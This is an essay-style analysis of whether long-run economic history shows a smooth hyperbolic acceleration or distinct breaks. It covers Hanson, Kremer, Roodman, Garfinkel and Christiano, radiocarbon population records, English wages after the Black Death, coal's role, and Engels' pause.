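Hanson defends his extrapolation by arguing that past transitions are among the few concrete guides available. In IEEE Spectrum he grants that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but thinks it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see." Similar forecasts before farming or industry would also have sounded absurd. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, though he sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The defence answers anyone who treats the current doubling time of 15 years as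 fixed, but it gives little support to a particular date or speed. Hanson's wording became more cautious, and the abstract of the later version says that the record "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days within a century. His case that human-level machines could cause such a switch rests on the economics of a manufactured workforce, not on this pattern.

### Shalizi's long nineteenth century

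*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* is a very short blog post that Shalizi introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion." Shalizi lists six features that people expect of a future Singularity and finds all of them in the nineteenth century.

The collapse of distance is the easiest of these to verify, since we can compare how long goods and messages took to cross an ocean before and after steamships and the telegraph. We could also test the unpredictability of technology by scoring old forecasts, though Shalizi scores none. Marx and Engels provide at least some testimony from the time. In 1848 they listed railways and electric telegraphs and asked what earlier century had had "even a presentiment" of such productive forces. DeLong quotes both this passage and Shalizi in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*.

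A profound transformation of human life can be partly measured, for example by the share of people who farm, but Shalizi doesn't specify how large a change would be enough. The fusion of humanity and machines is even vaguer. It might include a mill worker tending a power loom, or it might require something closer to an artificial limb.

The last two criteria are the most original. Shalizi points to vast, inhuman systems of information processing, by which he means markets and bureaucracies, and to their relentless expansion. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), Shalizi's frequent co-author, explains the idea with car batteries. A battery maker doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what it costs, because the price condenses knowledge that no single person could hold. Official categories condense knowledge for states in a similar way. Before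 the modern era, people dealt mostly with neighbours, relatives and lords they knew. Afterwards they depended on systems that no individual could understand, and that could take away their livelihoods without anyone intending it.

These systems take the place of the superhuman intelligence in Vinge's definition. They solve problems beyond any individual's capacity, but Shalizi says they are not intelligent as we experience intelligence, and he apologises for calling their tendency to spread a "drive". Vinge would not accept the substitution, since a market can't design a better market the way Good's machine designs a better machine. Such systems also existed before the nineteenth century. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, traces the pattern back to the bureaucracy of the Roman Empire. Their scale and reach did change in the nineteenth century,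 and historians could measure both, but again no threshold separates a singularity from mere growth.

The end date, 1918, is the weakest part. Each of the six criteria describes something that began or spread in the nineteenth century, and all of them still applied after 1918. Technology remained unpredictable, for example, and bureaucracies kept growing. Shalizi seems to have moved away from the date. In *AI as Social Technology*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) say that the Singularity began two centuries ago and describe AI as "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution."

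### DeLong's version and the growth after 1945

DeLong, whose output series Hanson used, adopted Shalizi's idea and gave it more economic content. He argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, a 2013 post he later republished, that economic life before 1800 changed so slowly that it was background to history, but that since about 1750 it has driven history. In the richest regions, the farming, spinning, digging and carrying that occupied most people for millennia now occupy a small and shrinking minority. His introduction to the republished post dates the "real singularity" from 1776 to 1914.

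Those dates are hard to square with his other work. In RealClearPolicy's *The Economist Who Knows the Miracle Is Over* (2022), he says that by 1870 "things have not really changed that much for most people." If so, two thirds of the singularity had passed before it changed most people's lives much. In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, he describes a process that sped up in 1870 and has not ended. Every thirty years or so, a fifth of the world economy becomes five times as productive while the rest improves by a quarter, which doubles the average. Before 1870, the leading sectors took a century to make the same gain, and did so only within 400 miles of Dover and in that region's North American offshoots.

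It is hard to argue that a singularity in growth finished by 1918, because the fastest growth on record came after 1945. On De Long's figures without the new-goods credit, output took about 40 years to double around 1900 but only 15 by the 1970s.

DeLong's account suggests that the later growth was mostly the spread of patterns the richest countries had already set. In 2013 only 5 percent of people lived in countries with an average income above $40,000, and most of the rest were still on what he calls the stairway to modernity. This explanation has some merit, because average world income can grow much faster than the richest countries' usual 2 percent or so a year while poorer countries catch up, and population growth peaked in the same decades. The economist J. W. Mason goes further in *The Singularity Is Over*. He asserts that innovation over the past half-century has been slower than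 in any fifty-year period since the late eighteenth century, though he cites no measure. A reader replied that for countries such as China the Industrial Revolution was still happening.

The reply about catching up can be used to defend the claim that the decisive inventions and institutions came early, but not the claim that the acceleration ended in 1918. If the singularity was the period in which growth changed speed, it ran from the eighteenth century to roughly the 1960s. Hanson's reading of the later data fits these dates better than his own preferred curve does. He notes in IEEE Spectrum that world growth was fairly steady between 1950 and 2003, as it should be if the switch was complete and the economy now doubles about every 15 years.

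### Naudé's terminal phase

The economist Wim Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also treats industrialisation as a unique break, but one that began the last phase of human existence. He uses a model that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's habitable period. If intelligent life required k improbable steps, each of which would normally take far longer than the time available, the probability that all of them have happened by time t is proportional to t^k. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, so if intelligent life appears at all, it usually does so near the end of the habitable period.

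Naudé lists six such steps towards industry: a large population, knowledge, the demographic transition, good institutions, a scientific culture and cheap energy. He dates the last to about 1700. He compares the economy to a cancer, in which a cell accumulates several mutations and multiplies until the tumour kills its host.

The data don't support the six steps. When Naudé fitted the formula to world output between the years 1 and 1700, he got a k of 0.6. He kept six anyway and replaced the output estimates with a series constructed to follow a sixth power, which is why the new series resembles the incidence of cancer. The formula also describes the probability of an event, and there is no clear reason why output should follow it. One of the steps is out of order, because the world's demographic transition came long after 1700, and population growth was still rising until 1968. Naudé says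 that output took about 6,000 years to double before industry, but his own table implies about 940.

A more basic difficulty is that human history has no known deadline like the one in Carter's model, where the ageing Sun eventually makes Earth uninhabitable. Without one, we can't tell whether 300,000 years was late. Naudé suggests that civilisation may be in its final 10 to 20 percent. If he is counting those 300,000 years, another 33,000 to 75,000 remain, yet he gives 13,000 as the likely maximum. That figure comes from a different argument, which assumes that we live at a random moment in the industrial era. Its 95 percent range runs from 8 years to 13,000 years, which is too wide to be very informative.

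His argument from physics doesn't depend on any of this. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, as it has historically, the waste heat would bring the oceans to boiling point in about 414 years, even with no carbon emissions. At the 1.84 percent that Naudé estimates for economic growth since 1750, it would take about 510 years. He also considers a superintelligence that raises economic growth to 35 percent a year, and gets 26 years. He assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as output but mistakenly divides by the full 35 percent, so the correct figure is 30 years. These calculations show that energy use on Earth can't keep growing at such rates for long, but not that civilisation would collapse when growth stopped, because growth could slow down well before the heat became dangerous.

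## Whether the historical record shows one acceleration or a break

The two accounts differ mainly over the farming era, from about 10,000 BCE to 1700. If growth followed a hyperbola, it was already speeding up then, but if industrialisation was a break, it need not have been. Evidence from this period could decide between the two accounts, but it is also the period with the worst data.

### Garfinkel's case for a one-off transition

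Ben Garfinkel tested Kremer's account in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (September 2020) and found almost no evidence that modern growth continued an older hyperbolic trend. He leans towards the explanation he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell, or a new feedback loop started, and the economy moved from slow to fast growth within a few centuries.

Garfinkel prefers this view more because of the history than because of how well curves fit the data. Before industry, most of the economy was farming. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, and nobody could store the power of a waterwheel or send it elsewhere. Goods and news travelled at the speed of a horse or a sailing ship. Most people were poor, uneducated and unfree, few believed in progress, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth.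 Garfinkel recalls from his reading that China's growth between 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets, and much less from machines. If growth had such different sources before and after 1800, a single equation with fixed constants seems unlikely to describe both periods.

The Industrial Revolution was also very local. If more people meant more inventions, China, with something like 30 times Britain's population, should have been far ahead. Garfinkel finds an explanation like the economic historian Robert Allen's more natural. Allen argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and that high wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

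Paul Christiano objected in the comments to the length of Garfinkel's list. He argued that one change, such as the switch from foraging to farming, can make growth jump, but seven separate changes would normally come at different times and add up to a gradual acceleration. Anyone proposing a longer list therefore has to explain why everything on it changed together. Garfinkel answered that these things did change within the same few centuries and probably helped cause one another, though he admitted that historians' causal accounts are never entirely satisfying. Roodman added that economists already count institutions and culture as part of "technology", and that larger populations try out more of those too. This broad definition defends Kremer's equation against the objection but makes it harder to test, because almost any cause of growth a historian discovers will then count as technology.

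They disagreed about China for a similar reason. Garfinkel cited estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by about a quarter, which suggests that China was not approaching an industrial revolution. Christiano replied that at this scale a delay of 500 years is ordinary noise. A noisy hyperbola does allow such a delay, but one that allows this much variation can't explain why industry began in Britain in the eighteenth century, which is what most historians want to know.

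### Roodman's test of nineteenth-century growth

Roodman's version of the hyperbola includes random shocks, so he could test how unusual each period's growth was. In his Open Philanthropy essay, he did this for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, each time fitting the model only to earlier data and simulating many paths forward. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, even though the fit for 1870 already included the fast growth before 1820. All four results since 1990 were at low percentiles.

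If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order. One result at the 95th percentile means little, because among 14 dates there is about an even chance of at least one that high. Three in a row above the 90th percentile are much stronger evidence against the model, because the chance of such a run anywhere in the series is about 1 percent. Roodman, whose curve is the main statistical case for continuity, concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

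When Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the model to the whole record, the percentiles rose steadily from 1820 to 1913 and then fell at every date from 1960. A one-time switch would leave this pattern, because growth would exceed a fitted hyperbola during the switch and fall short of it once the economy settled at a steady rate. Persistent luck could also leave it. Roodman's equation treats each shock as independent of the last, but Christiano thinks everyone can agree that one stagnant period makes another more likely. If good and bad centuries cluster, three high results in a row are less surprising. The test therefore counts more strongly against Roodman's description of the noise than against a long acceleration.

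AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) gives the opposite impression. It plots doubling times against output on compressed scales, and the Industrial Revolution appears "almost perfectly on trend". The page calls this analysis very crude and gives no considered view. On such a chart, a century of growth well above the curve looks like a small deviation.

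### Garfinkel's regression on early population

Garfinkel tested the earlier period by itself. He took population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards and fitted this equation:

growth rate of population = a × P^b

Here P is population and b plays the same role as B in Roodman's equation. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the estimates are compatible with plain exponential growth. As Garfinkel added later dates, b did not become significantly positive until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, b was positive for most of the record, but this result disappeared when he removed one data point, the 5,000 years in which farming began.

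Fits to the full record, like Kremer's, can't distinguish one continuous acceleration from a break. Suppose population had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by 2 percent a year ever since. Growth would be faster when population was larger, so the regression would return a positive b even though the growth rate had changed only once. Roodman's statistical rejection of exponential growth doesn't settle the question either, because he compared his curve with one constant growth rate for all of history, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel believes in.

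But the interval gives little support to a break either, because most of it lies above zero. The table shows what different values of b would mean for a population whose first doubling takes 1,000 years.

| b | Each doubling compared with the last | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15 percent longer | never |
| 0 | the same | never |
| 0.2 | 13 percent shorter | 7,700 |
| 0.5 | 29 percent shorter | 3,400 |
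| 1 | 50 percent shorter | 2,000 |

Even an exponent of 0.2 only postpones the singularity, and Garfinkel agreed with Roodman that whether the exponent exceeds zero is the more important question. Garfinkel's interval excludes Kremer's value of about 1, but Roodman's own estimate for population is only about half of Kremer's, near the top of that interval. Population estimates up to 1700 therefore can't distinguish steady growth from Roodman's curve.

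### Christiano's calculation

Christiano thought a regression was the wrong tool, because it is very sensitive to noise in individual periods. He preferred to compare two long stretches. Suppose the world grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. The preceding ten millennia contain 10,000 / 1,700, or about 5.9, periods of that length. Growth at the same rate would have multiplied the world's size by

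5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

By the usual estimates, the population grew about 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, from 4 million to 170 million. A 13,000-fold rise to 170 million would have had to start from about 13,000 people. If the fivefold figure is right, the population must therefore have grown faster after the year 1 than it did on average before.

The figure of 13,000 exaggerates the difference, because compounding over 10,000 years magnifies a small gap in annual growth rates. Fivefold growth in 1,700 years is about 0.095 percent a year, and 42-fold growth in 10,000 years is about 0.037 percent. The later rate is two and a half times the earlier one.

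It also depends heavily on the population around the year 0, as Christiano himself pointed out. If the world's population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the previous ten millennia, which is not far from 42. Kremer's growth rates imply about 546 million people in 1600. A population growing at a constant rate from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 546 million in 1600 would have reached about 277 million in the year 1. So if the true figure was about 60 percent higher than the usual estimate, growth after the year 1 was no faster than the average before it. Roodman uses an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75 percent for the population at that date.

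Christiano therefore provisionally accepted Garfinkel's main point, that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration, but this hardly changed his mind. He thinks growth tends to speed up every few doublings of output, so he measures history in doublings. By that measure, the five centuries after 1500, when growth clearly accelerated, count for about as much as the 11,500 years before them. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years would also look like acceleration while it was under way, and that the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas had given Old World populations a one-off boost. Someone who expects accelerations to come at random in calendar time would give the long early period much more weight than Christiano does.

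### Hanson's better fit

Hanson's comparison appears to settle the question in favour of separate growth modes. His sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8 percent on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, missed by 10 percent.

Part of the difference comes from flexibility. Four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate for each, while a hyperbola has at most three. Adding a term can never make the best fit worse, because the fitting procedure could set the new term to zero. Hanson found that three exponentials fitted visibly much worse than four, but the fourth was the mode he could only label with question marks. With enough terms, a sum of exponentials could follow all 54 data points very closely, whatever process produced them.

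Flexibility alone doesn't explain a gap this large, though. If the hyperbola were true and its errors independent, five extra parameters would typically reduce the squared errors by about a tenth, but the reduction was roughly 97 percent. Hanson's curves must therefore follow something in the data that a smooth hyperbola misses.

An apparent break may only be luck with lasting effects. After a plague or a burst of invention, an economy can stay below or above its old path for centuries, and a flexible curve will follow that deviation. Christiano tried fitting curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks. Two unrelated curves spliced together seemed to fit well even though the simulations contained no break.

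Roodman's criticism was more general. Any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, can be said to fit output if the error term absorbs every miss, so a comparison is only meaningful once the modeller specifies how the errors should behave. Hanson doesn't do this. When Roodman does it for his own model, the model performs poorly because its errors come in long runs in the same direction. A fair comparison would need a version of Hanson's modes with random shocks built in, but Roodman had seen no simple equation that produces growth in episodes.

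Christiano also argues from simplicity. Three exponentials can describe many more possible histories than one hyperbola can, so any particular set of three should start with a lower probability. Garfinkel, however, prefers a less tidy alternative to the hyperbola than three exponentials. He thinks growth within each era was probably irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling that rose when the era changed. This is plausible, but it predicts so little about the path of growth that hardly any population series could refute it.

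### How bad the early figures are

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman takes his uncertainty ranges from HYDE, a database built for climate modelling. These ranges are plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1, 25 percent for 1700 and 5 percent for 1900. HYDE's compilers don't say how likely the true figures are to fall within them.

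Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BCE may rest on an arithmetic error. It comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, who multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman repeated the multiplication and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. It remains unclear which number is wrong, but the answer affects the doubling time for Hanson's hunting mode. Growth from 10,000 people two million years ago to half a million in 750,000 BCE implies a doubling time of about 220,000 years, almost exactly the one Hanson reports. If there were already 9.65 million people in 750,000 BCE, population must have fallen to reach 4 million by 10,000 BCE.

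Estimates of world income per person differ on whether it rose or fell between the years 1 and 1000. Maddison's estimates fall from $467 to $453, while De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494.

To check how much such errors could affect his result, Roodman reran his estimate with the early output figures divided by as much as 2.7, and again with them multiplied by as much as 2.7, making smaller changes for later dates. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date of infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. His estimate would therefore change little if the early figures were all too high or all too low. The test doesn't show what would happen if only the figure for the year 1 were wrong, which is the error that would undo Christiano's comparison.

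### Evidence from radiocarbon

Archaeologists can track past population roughly without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date old charcoal, seeds and bones. More people leave more hearths and rubbish, so the number of dated remains from each century gives a rough index of population.

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) found that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04 percent a year for most of the past 12,000 years. Foraging populations grew as fast as those taking up farming at the same time. This fits poorly with both accounts. With B at 0.5, a 42-fold rise in population should have raised its growth rate more than sixfold, although a long-run average could hide a gradual increase. And if farming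 was a new growth mode, farming populations should have grown faster than foraging ones.

Studies of single regions often find a surge when farming arrives. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a marked change in growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu to about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* uses cemeteries as an independent check, since young people make up a larger share of the dead in a growing population. An index of the share of young skeletons rose from 0.16 among foragers to 0.27 among early farmers. Growth lasted about 720 years and was followed by nearly a thousand years of relative stability. Garfinkel also saw a short spike followed by a plateau or a decline in many of the radiocarbon graphs he collected.

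Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, argue that these surges resemble the Industrial Revolution on a smaller scale. In eight regions, they identified periods of uninterrupted population growth, which lasted 365 years on average. In almost every period, the growth rate rose with population at first, then fell. They attribute the rise to people cooperating and improving their technology, and the fall to competition for resources. If they are right, Kremer's feedback loop operated repeatedly but reached a limit each time.

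However, their method would produce much of this pattern by itself. A stretch of uninterrupted growth begins and ends with growth near zero, so the rate has to rise and fall in between. Smoothing the data with 200-year averages makes the curve look even more regular. The breaks they found are more informative than the waves. The main upward shift came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 2,300 in Australia, though the statistical procedure assumed exactly one shift per region.

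Dates this far apart help explain why the two sides disagree about the same past. If each region jumps at a different time, the world total rises fairly smoothly. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the exchange under Garfinkel's post, argued similarly that each invention raises output for a while and then runs out of places to spread, but that many inventions close together look like continuous growth. A smooth world curve is therefore compatible with sharp local breaks, such as one in Britain around 1800.

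The radiocarbon record also has serious biases. Older remains are more likely to have decayed, and archaeologists dig far more in some places than in others. Lima and colleagues chose their eight regions from 17 partly because the others looked more distorted. Christiano distrusts the method most when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, which is when a transition would occur. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that these data provide almost no evidence about the dispute.

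### What the record can support

No plausible correction to the data removes the overall rise in growth. At 0.04 percent a year, population takes about 1,700 years to double, while at the peak rate of 1968 it would have taken 33. A 60 percent error in the estimate for the year 1 can erase an acceleration within the farming era, but no error of that size could close the fiftyfold gap between these two rates. The surviving evidence can't show how smoothly growth rose from one to the other. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than Roodman's curve implies, which favours some kind of break, but earlier centuries are too poorly measured to show whether growth was steady until then.

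The choice between one acceleration and a break matters less for forecasting than the debate over it suggests. Garfinkel, the main sceptic, thinks that someone who believes growth has jumped twice should still put the chance of another jump above half. Karnofsky writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that better data might well show gradual acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others, and that his case for explosive growth this century would be only somewhat weaker if the hyperbolic pattern did not hold. Christiano sums up what he infers from the historical trend as "maybe, maybe not". That conclusion is weak, but it is enough to undermine the assumption that the past century's growth rate is permanent.

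## Why living standards barely rose before industry and what changed

Early world totals are too uncertain to show when growth sped up, but England's records are much better. They give building workers' daily wages and a rough population count back to the thirteenth century. These figures show large swings in living standards but almost no lasting gain before 1600.

### Wages after the Black Death

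Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues cut England's population by about half. The worst, the Black Death of 1348, killed roughly a third. Fewer workers then shared the same land, and the real daily wage of an unskilled builder rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440. As the population recovered, wages fell again. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) show in *When Did Growth Begin?* that by 1630 both population and wages were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

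Daily wages probably exaggerate the swing, and nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the problem by collecting payments to workers on yearly contracts. They concluded that day wages overstate incomes in the Middle Ages and understate them during the Industrial Revolution. On their figures, people worked far fewer days after the Black Death, so yearly income rose by only 70 percent between 1270 and 1440. Days worked had recovered by the early seventeenth century and then climbed well above their old level. Humphries and Weisdorf therefore date the start of modern growth more than two centuries earlier than usual and attribute it to an "Industrious Revolution". But people who earn more by working more days give up leisure, and their higher income doesn't show that technology improved. Earlier estimates also show much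 smaller changes in days worked.

Fouquet and Broadberry (2015), in *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline*, compare yearly estimates of income per person for six European countries. They agree that sustained growth is recent, but find that many countries had decades of growth before industry, and many had long declines. Southern Europe lost its gains from the plague when its population recovered, as Malthus would have predicted, while the north kept more of them. Slate Star Codex attributes the difference to further plagues and to later marriage in north-western Europe, which meant fewer children.

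*Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) also estimates that England and the Low Countries grew faster than southern Europe between 1300 and 1800, and attributes much of the gap to Atlantic trade. Its estimates correlate with body height in the eighteenth century and with church building in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. These correlations are better evidence for the estimates than their agreement with a pattern historians already accepted.

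Stagnation before industry therefore means that incomes sometimes rose but the gains did not last. The historian Jack Goldstone calls the good periods "efflorescences" and finds them in places including ancient Greece, Song China and seventeenth-century Holland. The evidence for flat average incomes is weaker outside Europe, because world income estimates rest largely on the assumption that people lived at subsistence level.

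### Separating productivity from population

Wages are a poor guide to technical progress when plague can double them. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore ask how much of each wage change population can explain, and count the rest as productivity, meaning output from given amounts of land and labour. In its simplest form, their model is the Malthusian equation applied to wages:

wage = constant × productivity × (land / workers)^α

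The exponent α measures how strongly the fixed supply of land holds wages down as the number of workers grows. Taking logarithms gives

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log workers

Given wages and population, calculating productivity requires only α. The Black Death can be used to estimate α because it killed workers for reasons unrelated to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. They estimate α at 0.70. At that value, halving the number of workers raises wages by about 62 percent. Daily wages eventually rose by much more, perhaps partly because people worked fewer days, which made labour even scarcer.

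The full model adds capital, plagues and a population that grows faster when incomes are higher. It can estimate the effect of population on wages from all six centuries of data instead of the Black Death alone, and the results are similar. The table gives average productivity growth per decade in three versions.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
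| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

In all three versions, productivity starts to grow around 1600. They differ much more over the Industrial Revolution, because the first two count any escape from dependence on land as productivity growth, while the third, the preferred version, counts it separately. If days worked changed as Humphries and Weisdorf estimate, the third version's two growth rates become 3 and 6 percent, because productivity must have risen more to keep wages up while people worked more.

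The year 1600 is only the most likely start date for growth. In the simplest version, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59 percent, and before 1680 it is 73 percent. The estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 is also approximate. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500, and the English data can't rule that out.

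The results also depend on using wage and population data rather than other evidence. The economic historian Gregory Clark, who compiled the wage series, had estimated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find it 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Their result fits better than Clark's with Robert Allen's estimate that farm productivity rose by 162 percent over the same period. They traced part of their disagreement with Clark to an error in one of his series.

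These estimates only partly show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped. The model allows average productivity growth to change only twice, once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800 and once in 1810, a date chosen in advance. A gradual acceleration would therefore appear as two steps. The simplest version of the model shows a slight sign of gradual acceleration, with growth of 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810.

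An early start weakens some explanations of why growth began. Growth began well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power and, on one influential account, made property secure enough for growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think printing, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and overseas trade are better candidates. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade.

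The timing is also hard to explain with Kremer's feedback loop. England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, so a larger English population can't explain why productivity rose after 1630 but not after 1300. Kremer could reply that the number of people whose ideas reached England had grown, both because world population was larger and because ships and books carried ideas further. But if better communication was the main reason, growth depended on more than the number of potential inventors.

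### What land rents and coal show

England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With the land exponent fixed, adding so many workers to the same land should have lowered wages sharply, but wages rose after 1800. Either productivity grew very fast or land had become less important to production.

Land rents help to distinguish the two. If the exponents in the model stay fixed, total rents and total wages keep the same ratio, however productive the economy becomes. After 1760 the wage bill grew enormously, but rents rose only modestly. To match this, land's exponent has to fall from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860, while labour's rises from 0.23 to 0.36. Rents then fall by about two thirds relative to wages. (The 0.54 describes the same economy as the earlier 0.70, but allows for capital adjusting when the population changes.)

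Bouscasse and colleagues attribute most of this change to coal. Before coal, energy came mainly from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which need land. The table shows energy use in England and Wales in petajoules.

| Year | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1750 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

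Coal supplied nearly 80 times as much energy in 1850 as firewood had in 1560. England's forests could not plausibly have expanded enough to match that.

Steam engines explain less of the change than this suggests, at least at first. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, and burning it for heat reduced the need for woodland even without engines. The model holds land's exponent fixed until the 1760s because the capital data start only then. Some of the productivity growth in the model after 1600 may therefore also have been coal replacing land.

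The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam brought gains only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy, as Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?*. Garfinkel, in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also thinks coal mattered little before the nineteenth century. The economists Tepper and Borowiecki attribute Britain's breakthrough mainly to better technology and the move out of farming, with coal playing only a minor role. The move out of farming would also make land less important, so their dispute with Bouscasse and colleagues is more about coal than about land.

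The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Allen gives land a weight of only 15 percent in his breakdown of the sources of British growth from 1760 to 1900. Bouscasse and colleagues note that an exponent equals a share of income only under a special assumption, but their alternative calculation for the pre-industrial economy still gives land 46 percent. Trade could also account for part of the fall, because importing cotton or grain is like using land abroad. A model that doesn't treat trade separately can make it look as if production needs less land.

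### Engels' pause

Wages lagged behind output in the early decades of industrialisation. Economists call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that factory owners were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Some workers did much worse than average wages suggest, such as the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, whose wages collapsed when machines took over weaving.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause in wage growth to population growth. The English population grew by about 45 percent between 1750 and 1800. With an exponent of 0.70 relating wages to population, that alone would have cut wages by nearly a quarter, but wages fell only slightly between 1730 and 1800. They argue that productivity was already growing, and that the gains supported more people at roughly the same wage. In their view, the pause was the last phase of the Malthusian economy rather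 than a result of machines replacing workers.

Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, puts the profits of capital at the centre. His yearly growth rates for Britain show when the gap opened.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's account, new machinery raised the demand for capital before enough capital was available. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income doubled from 20 to 40 percent, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to around half. Owners saved and invested much of their profit, and once capital had caught up with the new technology, wages grew at least as fast as output. Allen agrees that wages would not have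 stagnated without population growth, but he doesn't think population growth was the only cause.

The two explanations partly concern different decades. Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's wage series, in which wages stagnate in the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800. In the series Allen uses, wages stagnate for a generation after 1800. The two also explain different things. Population growth can explain why wages stood still while productivity rose, but it can't explain a gap between wages and output per worker, because in the Malthusian equation it lowers both in the same proportion. The model's rising exponent for labour would even make wages grow faster than output per worker. If the gap in Allen's figures is real, something else must have caused it.

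Whether the gap is real depends on the wage and output data. Allen calculates profits as what remains of national income after wages and rents, so any underestimate of wages makes profits look higher. Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's data, which would make workers the main winners. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker outgrew what wages could buy, but that the labour share hardly changed. He distinguishes between what a wage buys and what it costs the employer, measured in the goods the worker makes. If cloth becomes cheaper and bread doesn't, a weaver's pay can keep pace with the cloth he produces while his family eats no better. He finds that wages measured in workers' own products roughly kept up with productivity. If he is right, the pause is weak evidence that early machines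 shifted income from workers to owners.

### How weakly population responded

In a strict Malthusian economy, population growth would have cancelled the gains after 1600 within a few generations. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population responded to income much more slowly than that. Allowing for changes in days worked, they estimate that doubling real income raised population growth by only about 6 percentage points a decade, and that the population took around 115 years to recover half its loss after a plague. If days worked were constant, the recovery took about 356 years, but that estimate is so imprecise that the data are compatible with population not responding to income at all. Two earlier studies estimated 107 and 431 years.

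Steady technical progress could therefore raise wages permanently even in a Malthusian economy. The long-run wage is the one at which population grows just fast enough to cancel further gains:

log of long-run wage = constant + productivity growth / (α × γ)

Here γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With the pre-industrial value of α, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade doubles the long-run wage compared with no growth, and growth of 6 percent quadruples it. With the 1860 value, which is less than half as large, 6 percent growth raises the wage 18-fold, because the wage depends exponentially on productivity growth divided by α.

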